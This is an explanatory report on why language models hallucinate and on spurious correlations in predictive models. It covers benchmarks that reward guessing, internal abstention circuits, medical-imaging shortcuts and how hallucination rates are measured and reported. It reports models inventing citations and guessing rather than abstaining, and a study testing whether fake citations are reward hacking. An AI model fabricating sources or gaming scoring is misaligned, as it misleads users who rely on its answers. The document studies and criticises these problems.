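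*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) adds an argument based on questions that no computer program can always answer correctly. The best known is whether a given program will eventually stop or run for ever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can decide this, so a model that always answers yes or no will be wrong about infinitely many programs. Users do ask chatbots whether a piece of code will finish, which makes this example less artificial than a truth designed to contradict the model. But the argument only covers models that must answer yes or no, and a model could decline to answer. The paper objects that a refusal would show the model to be incomplete, which is true, but a model that refuses has not stated a falsehood.

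Even if a language model fails on infinitely many questions, those failures may not matter in practice. For example, infinitely many questions are longer than a million words, and almost nobody asks them. Suzuki and colleagues make this kind of objection in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025), and argue that "innate" inevitability cannot explain the problems people actually have with language models.

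The inevitability proof does support the modest conclusion that nobody can build a model that answers every possible question correctly. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) infers from it that developers should aim to reduce and manage hallucinations, with outside sources and human help, because they cannot eliminate them. That advice is sensible with or without the proof. But the proof gives no error rate, so if a legal research tool invents 5% of its citations, the vendor cannot use the proof to claim that a lower rate was impossible.

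### Why guessing pays

A model can escape the theorem by declining to answer, and developers have had some success training models to do this during post-training. But Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests undermine this effort. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing has a higher expected score than declining whenever the guess could be right. If a model has no information about someone's birthday, for example, a random guess earns an expected 1/365 of a point, while "I don't know" earns zero.

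The researchers examined ten benchmarks that appear on influential leaderboards or that developers often report. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, scores answers to real users' requests on a ten-point scale, and its instructions suggest that an admission of ignorance might earn 3 or 4 while a fair answer with factual errors earns 5 or 6.

The effect on rankings can be large. Kalai and colleagues gave two OpenAI models the 4,326 short factual questions in a benchmark called SimpleQA, first without mentioning how they would be marked and then with an instruction to guess when unsure:

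| Model | Instruction | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | None | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | None | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | Guess if unsure | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini | Guess if unsure | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

Without the instruction, o4-mini has higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, although it gives nearly four times as many wrong answers. With the instruction, GPT-5-mini is slightly ahead. Most people who rely on a chatbot for facts would prefer GPT-5-mini's behaviour in the first row, but it would rank second on a leaderboard based on accuracy.

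The same incentive can make a useful safeguard look harmful. In another experiment, the researchers had a model answer each question twice and decline if the two answers disagreed. For GPT-5, the published scores imply that wrong answers fell from about 44% to about 14% of questions. Right answers also fell, from 49% to 42%, so a developer judging by accuracy alone would reject the change. The researchers propose deducting points for errors and telling the model so in advance. Web search does not remove the incentive to guess, because guessing can still raise the score whenever a search finds nothing.

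All this shows that common tests reward guessing. It is weaker evidence that the tests cause hallucinations. Developers publish these scores and use them to compare models, but the paper includes no experiment that trains otherwise identical models under different marking schemes. Developers also measure other things, and GPT-5-mini's many refusals show that at least one developer was willing to release a model that scores worse on accuracy.

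### What happens inside a model

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic looked inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, for anything that distinguishes a guess from an answer the model has good grounds for. They studied features, which are patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognisable concepts. Some features, active by default, push the model towards saying that it cannot answer. Others respond to familiar names and suppress those default features. The model therefore answered questions about the basketball player Michael Jordan but declined to say what sport was played by "Michael Batkin", a name the researchers had made up. When they artificially activated the features for familiar names, it said that Batkin played chess. The researchers suggested that some ordinary hallucinations arise this way, when a model recognises a name but has learned little else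 about the person.

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked for a more general mechanism in ten open models from five families. They used questions with no definite answer, questions about a passage that does not contain the answer, and questions that need several documents, one of which the researchers had removed. Just before its first word, a model has a score for every word it might begin with. The researchers took the highest score among words that begin an answer and subtracted the highest among words that begin an admission of ignorance. The sign of the difference matched what the model went on to do 97.6% of the time.

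This margin was usually lower for unanswerable questions, and it distinguished them from answerable ones with an average AUC of 0.81. The models therefore contained information about which questions could not be answered, but they still leaned towards answering more than a quarter of the unanswerable ones.

The researchers looked for the components responsible by attaching an adjustable control to each one and letting an algorithm turn the controls up or down to separate answerable from unanswerable questions. Typically, about 5% of the components had a consistent influence. Those that favour answering tend to act in the model's earlier layers, while those that favour abstaining tend to act later, often too weakly to reverse the existing lean towards an answer.

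The researchers then strengthened each group up to threefold:

| Change | Answers to unanswerable questions | Refusals of answerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.6% | 32.0% |
| Strengthen components that favour answering | 41.8% | 21.0% |
| Strengthen components that favour abstaining | 19.7% | 41.5% |

The components therefore affect the decision, but each gain in one column brings a roughly equal loss in the other. Much stronger amplification of the components that favour answering almost eliminated refusals, whereas amplifying the others a thousandfold still left many unsupported answers.

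Removing the components that favour abstaining made the models switch from abstaining to answering more often than the reverse, as expected. But removing the ones that favour answering also made the models answer more, and it damaged their ability to tell the two kinds of question apart, so those components evidently do more than push towards an answer. Nguyen and colleagues also trained a small program to decide when to abstain, using the whole group of components as input. It was 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the models themselves, which is good evidence that the models carry information their answers do not reflect.

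The study is narrower than the word "hallucination" in its title suggests, because it covers only questions that cannot be answered. It would exclude wrong answers to answerable questions, such as the three incorrect dates DeepSeek-V3 gave for Kalai's birthday. The main experiments also used models far smaller than the leading commercial ones.

### Fake citations and the incentive to answer

A model may invent a court case because it has not learned a real one, or because answers with citations earned approval during training. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) tried to separate the two explanations. Naboulsi registered the hypotheses and methods before querying any model, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards.

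The study used 900 questions, 300 each on American federal case law, scientific literature and medicine. In each field, 100 questions were about well-known works, 100 about real but obscure works cited only 2 to 49 times, and 100 about things that do not exist. Naboulsi tested three families of open models, each as a base model and after each of three successive stages of post-training. Naboulsi predicted that if training rewards answers that look well sourced, invented citations should increase most for the obscure works, where a real source exists but the model is unlikely to have memorised it.

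Invented citations increased sharply with post-training. For obscure works, the estimated share of answers containing at least one rose from 4.8% in base models to 56.7% at the final stage. Contrary to the prediction, the increase was about as steep for well-known works. Each stage of training raised the odds of an invented citation 1.09 times as much for obscure works as for well-known ones, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.98 to 1.21, which includes no difference.

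With twelve models, the study had only a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the expected size. Naboulsi added three more, which raised the chance to 83%, and the ratio fell to 0.93. This is fairly good evidence against the specific pattern Naboulsi expected, but it does not rule out a reward that encourages fake citations everywhere.

A second experiment changed only the prompt. When Naboulsi asked for at least two citations, the estimated share of answers with a fake citation rose from 34% to 74% in post-trained models. The request might have raised the rate only by making answers longer, so Naboulsi also asked for a long answer without mentioning sources. The rate was still 28 percentage points higher when the prompt asked for citations than when it asked for length. In the three original base models, asking for citations reduced fake ones, but it increased them in Qwen2.5-72B, a base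 model added later.

These results fit the incentive explanation, but they also fit a simpler one. Post-training teaches models to follow instructions, and a model that supplies two citations on request without being able to check them will invent some. Base models often do not provide the requested citations. Only 5% of answers from the OLMo-2 base model contained any citation, compared with 76% for the final version, so part of the increase comes from models citing more. Most of the increase also appeared in the first stage of post-training, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. That stage does not use a reward for pleasing an evaluator, which is evidence against such rewards being the main cause.

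Naboulsi showed that a careless evaluator would encourage the behaviour. A simple program scored answers on the number and appearance of their citations, without checking whether the cited works existed. It scored the post-trained model's answer above the base model's in 86% of pairs. When both answers had the same number of citations, this fell to 52%, almost no preference, so the program was rewarding quantity.

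The percentages are approximate. A language model with web access judged the citations that the databases could not confirm, and in a check against 150 citations that Naboulsi alone labelled by hand, the whole procedure caught 78% of the fakes. The models tested were open models with at most 72 billion parameters, so the rates are weak evidence about the leading commercial systems. To settle whether rewards cause fake citations, someone would have to train the same model under different rewards and compare the results, which Naboulsi did not do.

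## Why predictive models learn patterns that do not hold

Language models guess partly because tests reward guessing. Predictive models learn false patterns for a similar reason, because training counts how many examples a model gets right, regardless of how it gets them right. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the research, gives the example of a program that sorts photographs of birds into waterbirds and landbirds. As with the cows and camels, the program can sort most pictures correctly by looking at the background.

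### Spurious correlations and shortcuts

The survey defines the problem in terms of features, which can be anything from a single pixel to the colour of a wing. Some features are inputs, and others are targets that the model must predict. An input is relevant if the model should use it to solve the task in the intended way. A correlation between an irrelevant input and a target is spurious. It becomes a shortcut only when a model relies on it, and a model could in principle ignore every spurious correlation in its data.

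Whether a correlation is spurious depends on the task, not on the correlation's strength. If every waterbird in the collection had water behind it, the correlation would be perfect but still spurious for a program meant to recognise birds. A program for recognising habitats should use the background and ignore the bird.

Some spurious correlations come from the world. For example, pictures of waterbirds often show water because waterbirds spend more time there. Others exist only in the dataset, for example because the one photographer who signs her pictures happened to photograph only waterbirds. A model that identifies waterbirds by her signature will not recognize them in anyone else's pictures.

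### Patterns that arise by chance

Suppose a hospital records 10,000 features of 100 patients, and none of the features is related to who falls ill. Correlation is measured on a scale where 0 means no correlation and 1 or −1 means a perfect one. A typical feature will still show a correlation of about 0.1 with illness by chance. A developer who searches all 10,000 features will find about two dozen with correlations stronger than 0.3 in either direction, and the strongest will be about 0.4.

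Fan, Shao and Zhou (2015), in *Are Discoveries Spurious?*, worked out how strong the best chance correlation tends to be. For p independent features and n cases, their result implies roughly

r ≈ √((2 ln p − ln ln p) / n)

With 10,000 features and 100 patients, this is √((18.4 − 2.2)/100), or 0.40. A hundred times as many features would raise it only to 0.50, while a hundred times as many patients would cut it to 0.04. A developer worried about chance patterns should therefore collect more cases before discarding features.

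Models usually combine several features, which makes a close fit by chance more likely. *Challenges of Big Data Analysis* (2013) illustrates this with simulations of 60 cases and up to 6,400 unrelated variables that searched for both the best single variable and the best combination of four. Fan and colleagues used real genetic data on 90 people to predict the activity of one gene. A standard procedure selected 25 of 47,292 other measurements, and the resulting predictions had a correlation of 0.92 with the true values. The fair comparison is with the best 25 of 47,292 random features, which would also fit 90 people very well.

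*The Deluge of Spurious Correlations in Big Data* (Calude and Longo, 2016) argues that very large databases must contain meaningless regularities. The paper responds to a 2008 essay in which Chris Anderson, then editor of *Wired*, claimed that with enough data "the numbers speak for themselves". Part of the argument uses a theorem by the mathematician Bartel van der Waerden. Any string of nine 0s and 1s contains three identical digits that are evenly spaced. The eight-digit string 01100110 has no such triple, but adding a 0 to the end puts 0s in positions 1, 5 and 9, and adding a 1 puts 1s in positions 3, 6 and 9. Long enough strings must also contain longer patterns of this kind, even if the digits come from coin tosses. If each 1 stood for a day with a power cut, an analyst could mistake such a pattern for a cycle.

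Calude and Longo add that nearly all long strings of digits are random, meaning that no computer program much shorter than the string can produce it. They conclude that most correlations in large databases are spurious. The mathematics is sound, but "most" refers to all possible strings, and a hospital's records are not a random pick from those. The guaranteed patterns are also small for the amount of data. For instance, a string must have 1,132 digits before it is certain to contain six equal digits that are evenly spaced.

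Pawliuk and Waddell (2019), in *Using Ramsey Theory to Measure Unavoidable Spurious Correlations in Big Data*, suggest that a pattern can be meaningful only if it exceeds the minimum that is guaranteed to occur. In their example, someone with six shirts must wear at least one of them twice in a week, so wearing one twice is no evidence of a favourite, but wearing one three times might be. Even this is a weak test, because a person who picks one of six shirts at random every morning will wear some shirt three or more times in about 54% of weeks.

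Chance patterns are at least easy to expose by testing them on new data. In 100 new patients, the feature's correlation of 0.4 will probably drop to around 0.1 or less. Developers routinely hold back some of their data for such a test, which works as long as no information from the test cases has leaked into the training.

### Patterns that come from a skewed sample

Held-back data will not expose a false pattern if the same skew runs through all of it. Suppose a developer has scans of 100 sick and 100 healthy patients from two hospitals, each of which prints its own mark in the corner of the image. Hospital A takes the serious cases, so it scanned 90% of the sick patients but only 10% of the healthy ones:

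| | Sick | Healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital A's mark | 90 | 10 |
| Hospital B's mark | 10 | 90 |

A model that uses only the mark, and classifies everyone at hospital A as sick and everyone at hospital B as healthy, is correct for 180 of the 200 patients, or 90%. It will do about as well on held-back scans from the same hospitals. But if a region uses the model after each hospital starts scanning half of the sick patients and half of the healthy ones, it will be correct for only 50 sick patients at A and 50 healthy ones at B. That is 50%, no better than tossing a coin.

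The model may rely on the mark even if the scans contain a genuine sign of disease. For example, a shadow on the lung might give the right answer 80% of the time in any hospital, with errors unrelated to the mark. For a patient at hospital A without a shadow, the mark makes illness nine times as likely as health, and the missing shadow reduces those odds by a factor of four. The odds are still 2.25 to 1 in favour of illness, so a model that minimises errors will classify the patient as sick. Likewise, it will classify a patient at hospital B as healthy despite a shadow. Its predictions therefore always follow the mark, although the shadow would have been far more useful in the new region.

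*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* says one reason models use shortcuts is that the irrelevant feature can be less noisy than the relevant one. Training also tends to favour patterns that are simpler to learn. A very large model may memorise the exceptions, such as the ten sick patients at hospital B, instead of learning what the disease looks like. An experiment could show that the mark does not cause illness, but Bell and Wang point out that a model usually learns from a fixed snapshot of the world. The algorithm cannot move a patient to another hospital to see what changes.

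*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) found much the same problem in real data. The researchers had 158,323 chest X-rays from three American sources. The labels recorded pneumonia in 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai Hospital, 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% of those from a network in Indiana. A model trained on images from Mount Sinai and the NIH had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from those two places and 0.815 on images from Indiana. Ranking the Mount Sinai and NIH images only by which hospital they came from gave an AUC of 0.861. When the researchers tested the model on each hospital separately, so that knowing the hospital did not help, its AUC fell to 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH.

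To check whether the difference in pneumonia rates was responsible, they put together five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. Each set had the same overall rate of 5%, and only the division between the hospitals changed:

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at the NIH | AUC at these hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
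| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The models that did best on images from the hospitals where they were trained did worst on the Indiana images. The Indiana images included only 39 cases of pneumonia, so the figures in the last column are imprecise, but the gap between the two AUCs is statistically significant in every row except the first.

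The researchers also trained a separate network to identify which hospital an image came from, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH images. This is the network that learned to detect the metal token Bell and Wang describe, so the token is not direct evidence of what the pneumonia model used. Covering the token would not have hidden the hospital, because when the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, on average about 36 of them were each enough to identify the source with at least 95% confidence.

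A model built for a single hospital can have the same problem. Another network distinguished Mount Sinai's inpatient X-rays from its emergency department X-rays without a mistake. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and pneumonia was more common among the inpatients.

Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, some researchers took positive images from one dataset and negative images from another, so an image's source almost completely matched its label. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* found that models built this way owed most of their performance to shortcuts, or irrelevant clues. It also warns that a test at another hospital can miss a shortcut because the same clue may be present there. *Responsible and Regulatory Conform Machine Learning for Medicine* (Petersen, Potdevin and colleagues, 2022) lists further medical examples, including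 a system that diagnosed hip fractures mainly from patients' traits and hospital routines, almost regardless of the X-ray.

In a 2024 study, researchers at Dartmouth Health, an American hospital group, used a deliberately absurd task to demonstrate the problem. They trained simple image models to predict from knee X-rays which patients avoided refried beans or beer. Medical Independent (2025) reports AUCs of 0.63 for beans and 0.73 for beer. The beer result is about the same as the pneumonia model's on NIH images, and people might have mistaken it for a discovery if the target had been a plausible disease.

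According to Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer*, the models used clues such as differences in X-ray equipment and markers of the clinic. Removing these clues helped only slightly, because the models then learned others. Some of the signal may have come from the patients, since beer drinkers may differ from abstainers in sex or build, but the researchers found that a model could even learn the year an X-ray was taken.

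Work from 2025 and 2026 suggests that newer medical models still rely on shortcuts. *RoentMod* used image generation to add signs of one disease to normal chest X-rays, then tested existing models on the altered images. These models included foundation models, which developers train on large collections of data and adapt to many tasks. Adding one disease raised the predicted probability of others. Some of this increase may be reasonable, because diseases can look alike or occur together, but a model that treats one disease as evidence of another may raise a false alarm for a patient who has only the first. A shortcut in a foundation model could also pass into every tool that developers build on it. *SHORTKIT-ML* (Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues, 2026) offers a framework for detecting shortcuts in embeddings, the numerical summaries of images that such models produce.

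Shortcuts can also be hard to detect. *Mask of Truth*, a 2025 study, hid different parts of medical images and measured how well models still performed. The results gave strong evidence of shortcuts for chest X-rays, but the performance figures showed no sign of one for glaucoma, an eye disease. The study also warns against relying on maps of which parts of an image influence a model's output, since a model may use the wrong feature in the right part of the image.

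### Real patterns that answer another question

Some patterns hold in every hospital but still mislead. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a tube into the chest, so a model for detecting collapsed lungs may learn to detect tubes instead, as Zech and colleagues note. The tubes identify patients who already have a diagnosis, so the model could pass tests all over the world and still miss untreated patients in an emergency department.

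A similar mistake can affect a whole health system when developers train an algorithm to predict the wrong thing. American health systems use commercial algorithms to find patients with complex needs and offer them extra help. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined a widely used algorithm and found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same risk score. The algorithm predicted how much the health system would spend on a patient. Because Black patients had less access to care, the system spent less on them than on equally sick white patients. The researchers calculated that correcting the disparity would raise the share of Black patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

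An accurate prediction can produce this result. Suppose two patients have equally severe diabetes. One sees a specialist every month and costs $10,000 a year. The other lives far from a clinic, cannot take time off work and costs $6,000. A model that predicts both sums to the dollar will rank the first patient higher, although the second may need the extra help more. The link between a patient's circumstances and spending is real, and it would appear again in new data and at new hospitals. However, the model predicts spending, while the programme needs a measure of how sick patients are.

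More data would only make the cost predictions more precise. Finding the mistake requires comparing the scores with a measure of health, as Obermeyer and colleagues did. The same problem can arise when a benefits office trains a model on past findings of fraud, because what investigators found may differ from the fraud that took place.

### Patterns that stop holding

A model can also learn a sound pattern that later stops holding. People move, doctors change their methods, new diseases appear, and new cases gradually become less like those the model learned from. Researchers call this distribution shift. In *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024) studied a model that detected Covid-19 in chest X-rays from one American institution. Its AUC was 0.76 on patients from the original collection, which ended in February 2021, but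 only 0.67 on a second collection that ran until January 2022. The two periods overlap for most of a year, so time may not explain the whole drop. Still, a hospital that relied on the first figure would have expected too much of the model, even at the same institution.

Sometimes the model causes the change, because people act on its predictions and their actions shape the records used to train the next model. For example, a benefits office might cover two districts, each with 10,000 claims, of which 5% are fraudulent. In the first year, its staff check 600 claims in the north and 400 in the south because more of the staff live in the north. They find 30 fraudulent claims in the north and 20 in the south. A developer trains a model on these records and counts every unchecked claim as honest, so northern claims appear 50% more likely to be fraudulent than southern ones.

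In the second year, the office checks the 1,000 claims with the highest scores, all of them northern, and finds 50 frauds. The new records contain no southern fraud, so the next model will learn that southern claims are honest. Each year's results seem to confirm the last model, while the office investigates only northern claimants and misses southern fraud. If the developer had divided each district's first-year frauds by the number of checks there, the rate would have been 5% in both districts.

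Acting on a model's predictions can also change the patterns that later models learn. Suppose patients with a certain blood result die 20% of the time without treatment and 5% of the time with it, while 10% of other patients die. A model correctly flags the blood result as a sign of high risk, and the hospital treats everyone who has it. In the next set of records, those patients die half as often as the others. A new model trained on these records without information about the treatment will class them as low-risk. That pattern is real, but it holds only because the hospital is treating these patients. If the hospital stops treating them because of the new prediction, their death rate will return to 20%.

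### When the data cannot choose between models

In the example of the two hospitals, the mark was a more accurate predictor than the shadow, so training tended to select it. But two patterns can also be equally accurate. Suppose the shadow is right 90% of the time instead of 80%. One model uses only the shadow and another uses only the mark, and both score 90% on held-back scans from the original hospitals. In the new region, the first model still scores 90%, but the second scores 50%.

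D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call this problem underspecification, meaning that the data and the training method do not determine which of many equally good models the developer will get. The outcome can depend even on the random numbers used at the start of training. Underspecification differs from overfitting, in which a model learns its training examples too closely and does badly even on new cases from the same source. Both models in the example do well on such cases, so both would pass the usual check for overfitting.

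The two models can be equally accurate and still give different results for the same patient. If their errors are independent, their results differ for 18% of patients from the original hospitals, with each model alone correct for 9%. In the new region, their results differ for half of the patients. A patient's result can therefore depend on which model the hospital bought.

A larger test set from the same hospitals would make the two 90% scores more precise but would not help the buyer choose between the models. That choice requires evidence from outside those data, such as scans from a region where the mark and the disease do not occur together, or a radiologist's knowledge that a mark in the corner has nothing to do with the lungs.

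## Measuring how often a language model is wrong

A hallucination rate depends on the model and on five of the tester's choices: which questions to ask, whether the model may search the web, who marks the answers, how to score "I don't know", and what to divide the wrong answers by. These choices can matter more than the model. In October 2025 Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash had a rate of 0.7% on a test by the software company Vectara, according to The Day After AI's *Gemini 2.0 Flash Hits 0.7% Hallucination Rate*. Vice's *Google's Gemini 3 Flash Is Smart, Fast, and Weirdly Dishonest* reports a rate of 91% for a newer Google model on a different test. The gap is largely due to the tests. In Vectara's, the model summarises a document it is given, while in the other it answers hard questions from memory and correct answers are left out of the calculation.

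### Questions, search and marking

The 91% comes from AA-Omniscience, a test by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) describe the original version in *AA-Omniscience*. A program based on OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote 6,000 questions from authoritative sources on 42 topics in law, health, business, software, science and the humanities. Each question has a short, exact answer, such as a name or a date. The program rewrote or dropped vague questions. For example, "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" became a question about a Privy Council case decided in 2020. The researchers also tried the questions on leading models to make sure the questions were hard, so the error rate is far higher than it would be on everyday questions.

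Language models can also answer easy questions inconsistently. In November 2026 Google DeepMind launched Humanity's First Exam, which tests whether a model keeps answering simple questions correctly when the tester repeats or slightly rewords them (Levytam, 2026, *Google Launches 'Humanity's First Exam' to Test AI Reliability*). The best model scored 92.4%, according to *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026). Even a model that rarely makes mistakes can get such a score, because one wrong answer fails a whole series. If a model has a 99% chance of being right on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, it will get ten in a row right only about 90% of the time.

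AA-Omniscience tests models without web search. Jackson and colleagues argue that a model's memory matters even when the model can search, because searching well requires understanding a field's terms and acronyms. But many chatbots can search, so buyers should also test them with search switched on.

Marking thousands of answers by hand is slow, so another model usually does it. For the original AA-Omniscience, the researchers chose Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash because it agreed with human markers more closely than three alternatives. It grades each answer as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. Its instructions cover many borderline cases. If the right answer is version "1.5.0" of a program, "1.5" is incorrect. An answer that admits ignorance and then suggests two names counts as not attempted, even if both names are wrong. One example accepts 1.75 metres as the height of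 a man who is 1.73 metres tall, although an earlier rule requires numbers to be correct to the last significant figure.

A marker may also favour models related to it. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that questions written by GPT-5 could suit OpenAI's models, and using a Google model to mark Google's models raises a similar concern. For some of its other tests, Artificial Analysis uses three markers from different companies to reduce this bias.

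### Scoring "I don't know"

Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence target, t, in each question so that tests stop rewarding guesses. The model should answer only if it is more than t confident. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points.

The penalty makes it worth answering only above the target. If the model has a probability p of being right, the expected score for answering is

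p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

The expected score for answering is higher than the zero for "I don't know" when p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t. Multiplying out gives p − pt > t − pt, which simplifies to p > t.

The penalty for a wrong answer is 1 point when t is 0.5 and 9 points when t is 0.9. When t is 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3, although the 2025 paper misprints it as 2. The misprint changes whether a model with 70% confidence in its answer should give it. With a penalty of 3, answering has an expected score of 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2, so the model should decline. With a penalty of 2, the expected score is 0.7 − 0.6 = +0.1, so the model should answer.

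Some exams for people have worked this way, including India's engineering entrance exam and earlier versions of the American SAT. A buyer can work out a suitable target from how much harm a mistake does. Suppose a right answer saves a law firm 10 minutes and a wrong one takes 90 minutes to correct. The penalty should be nine times the reward, which corresponds to a target of 0.9. Kalai and colleagues consider it impractical to tailor a general benchmark to every use, but they argue that even an arbitrary target is fair if the test states it. One model could then do best at every target by becoming more cautious as the target rises. If the test does not state the target, developers have to guess how cautious their models should be.

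AA-Omniscience does not state a confidence target for answering. It deducts one point for a wrong answer, which corresponds to a target of 0.5, but models are told only that admitting ignorance is better than being wrong. A model could reasonably follow that instruction by answering when it is 60% sure, or by waiting until it is 95% sure. Jackson and colleagues also point out that a model that declined every question would have scored zero, which would have put it fourth among the 36 models they tested.

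Longer work needs a different rule, because a useful memo may contain one invented fact. On 120 legal tasks devised by the legal AI company Harvey, Artificial Analysis gives no credit for work that contains a material hallucination, even if it meets every other requirement, according to its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page. A law firm would probably agree with this rule, but someone who wants a first draft may find it too strict.

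### Choosing the denominator

Artificial Analysis reports three main figures for each model:

- **Accuracy** is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly.
- **Net score** is the number of right answers minus the number of wrong ones, per 100 questions.
- **Hallucination rate** is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get right, which includes wrong answers, partial answers and refusals.

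The third measure, the hallucination rate, is easy to misread. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, defines it as the number of incorrect answers divided by total answers. The article also reports that Gemini 3 Pro had an accuracy of 54% and a hallucination rate of 88%. These can't be shares of the same total, because they add up to more than 100%. The model failed to answer 46 of every 100 questions correctly, and it gave wrong answers to 88% of those 46, or about 40.

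In October 2026 the company moved to version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions. It removed questions that had become too easy or that it had published, and revised ambiguous or mistaken ones (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Most models score lower on the new version because the questions changed. The top net score is still much higher than in the original paper, having risen from 4.8 for Claude 4.1 Opus to 67 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

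Fable's accuracy is 79% and its net score is 67, so it must have answered about 79 − 67 = 12 of every 100 questions wrong. In total, it failed to answer 21 of every 100 correctly, so its hallucination rate is 12/21, or about 57%.

Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest rate on the current list, 4%, but only at its medium reasoning setting. A higher setting lets a model work for longer before it answers. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) describes the rate as the lowest among models that get at least 45% of questions right. At that setting, then, Carbon misses at most 55 questions in 100 and answers at most about 2.3 of those wrongly (4.2% of 55). Voss also writes that the model hallucinates "4.2% of the time", which overstates how often it is wrong.

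Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives more figures for the high setting: an accuracy of 58%, a hallucination rate of 11% and a net score of 54. These imply four or five wrong answers per 100 questions. The table uses 4.5 and compares Carbon at this setting with Fable at its maximum setting. The accuracy figures, net scores and Carbon's hallucination rate are published, and the other numbers are calculated from them.

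| Measure | Claude Fable 5.2 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers per 100 questions | 79 | 58 |
| Wrong answers per 100 questions | 12 | 4.5 |
| Wrong answers per 100 answers marked right or wrong | 13 | 7 |
| Wrong answers per 100 questions not answered correctly | 57 | 11 |
| Net score with a penalty of 1 | 67 | 54 |
| Net score with a penalty of 3 | 43 | 44.5 |
| Net score with a penalty of 9 | −29 | 17.5 |

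Anthropic could truthfully advertise the model that answers the most questions correctly and has the best net score, and Google could truthfully say that Carbon gives fewer than half as many wrong answers. Google could also correctly say that Fable's hallucination rate is five times Carbon's, but this would be likely to mislead, because part of the difference arises from Fable having fewer questions left to get wrong. A headline on an article by Martindale (2026), *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model*, calls Carbon "the least likely to hallucinate", but an earlier Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, had a lower hallucination rate when Artificial Analysis published its results for the high setting.

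Which model is better depends on the penalty for a mistake. With a penalty of 1, Fable is clearly better; with 3, the two are about level; and with 9, Carbon is far ahead. The last two rows are only a rough guide, since neither model was told about those penalties, and Fable might have declined more often if it had been. Artificial Analysis' overall index gives accuracy twice the weight of non-hallucination (100% minus the hallucination rate). Carbon scores about 68 on it and Fable about 67.

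A model can have a low hallucination rate simply because it rarely answers. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model, has the third-lowest rate on the current list, 8%. On an earlier version of the list, Artificial Analysis gave an even smaller model, MiniCPM5-1B, a rate of 1%. Such models know few of the answers, so they must have declined or only partially answered nearly all the other questions. A buyer comparing models should ask for the numbers of right answers, wrong answers and refusals, which are enough to calculate all the other measures.

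### Errors in answers to ordinary users

Some studies have examined chatbots in everyday use, which involves much more than obscure facts. The largest on news is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC. In May and June 2025, journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries asked free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity about the news, then judged about 3,000 answers.

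They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, though a problem did not necessarily make an answer false. The most common problem was poor sourcing, such as a missing or misleading citation, which affected 31% of the answers. Major accuracy problems affected 20%. Some of these came from out-of-date information, as when ChatGPT named Francis as the current pope after his death. The assistants declined only about 0.5% of the questions, so the error rate is almost the same whether one divides by questions or by answers. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, largely because of poor sourcing.

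The journalists knew the subject and could check answers against their own reporting, which makes them better judges than most. But broadcasters compete with chatbots for audiences, and the questions included a request to use the broadcaster's own material where possible. An assistant that gave a correct answer but credited it to the wrong outlet would have done badly on sourcing.

The BBC had found significant problems in 51% of answers in a smaller study of the same four products a few months earlier. Among answers that cited BBC content, 19% introduced factual errors, and 13% of the quotations attributed to BBC articles had been altered or did not appear in the article.

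Developers have much more varied evidence, because they can sample what their users ask. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported results on prompts representative of ChatGPT traffic, with web search available. The version that reasons before answering made at least one major factual error in 4.8% of its answers, compared with 11.6% for the faster version and 22% for the older o3. A model with web access checked the claims. People who independently checked a sample agreed with the model 75% of the time, and OpenAI's review of the disagreements suggested that the model was usually right. Outsiders cannot repeat this measurement, because they do not have the conversations.

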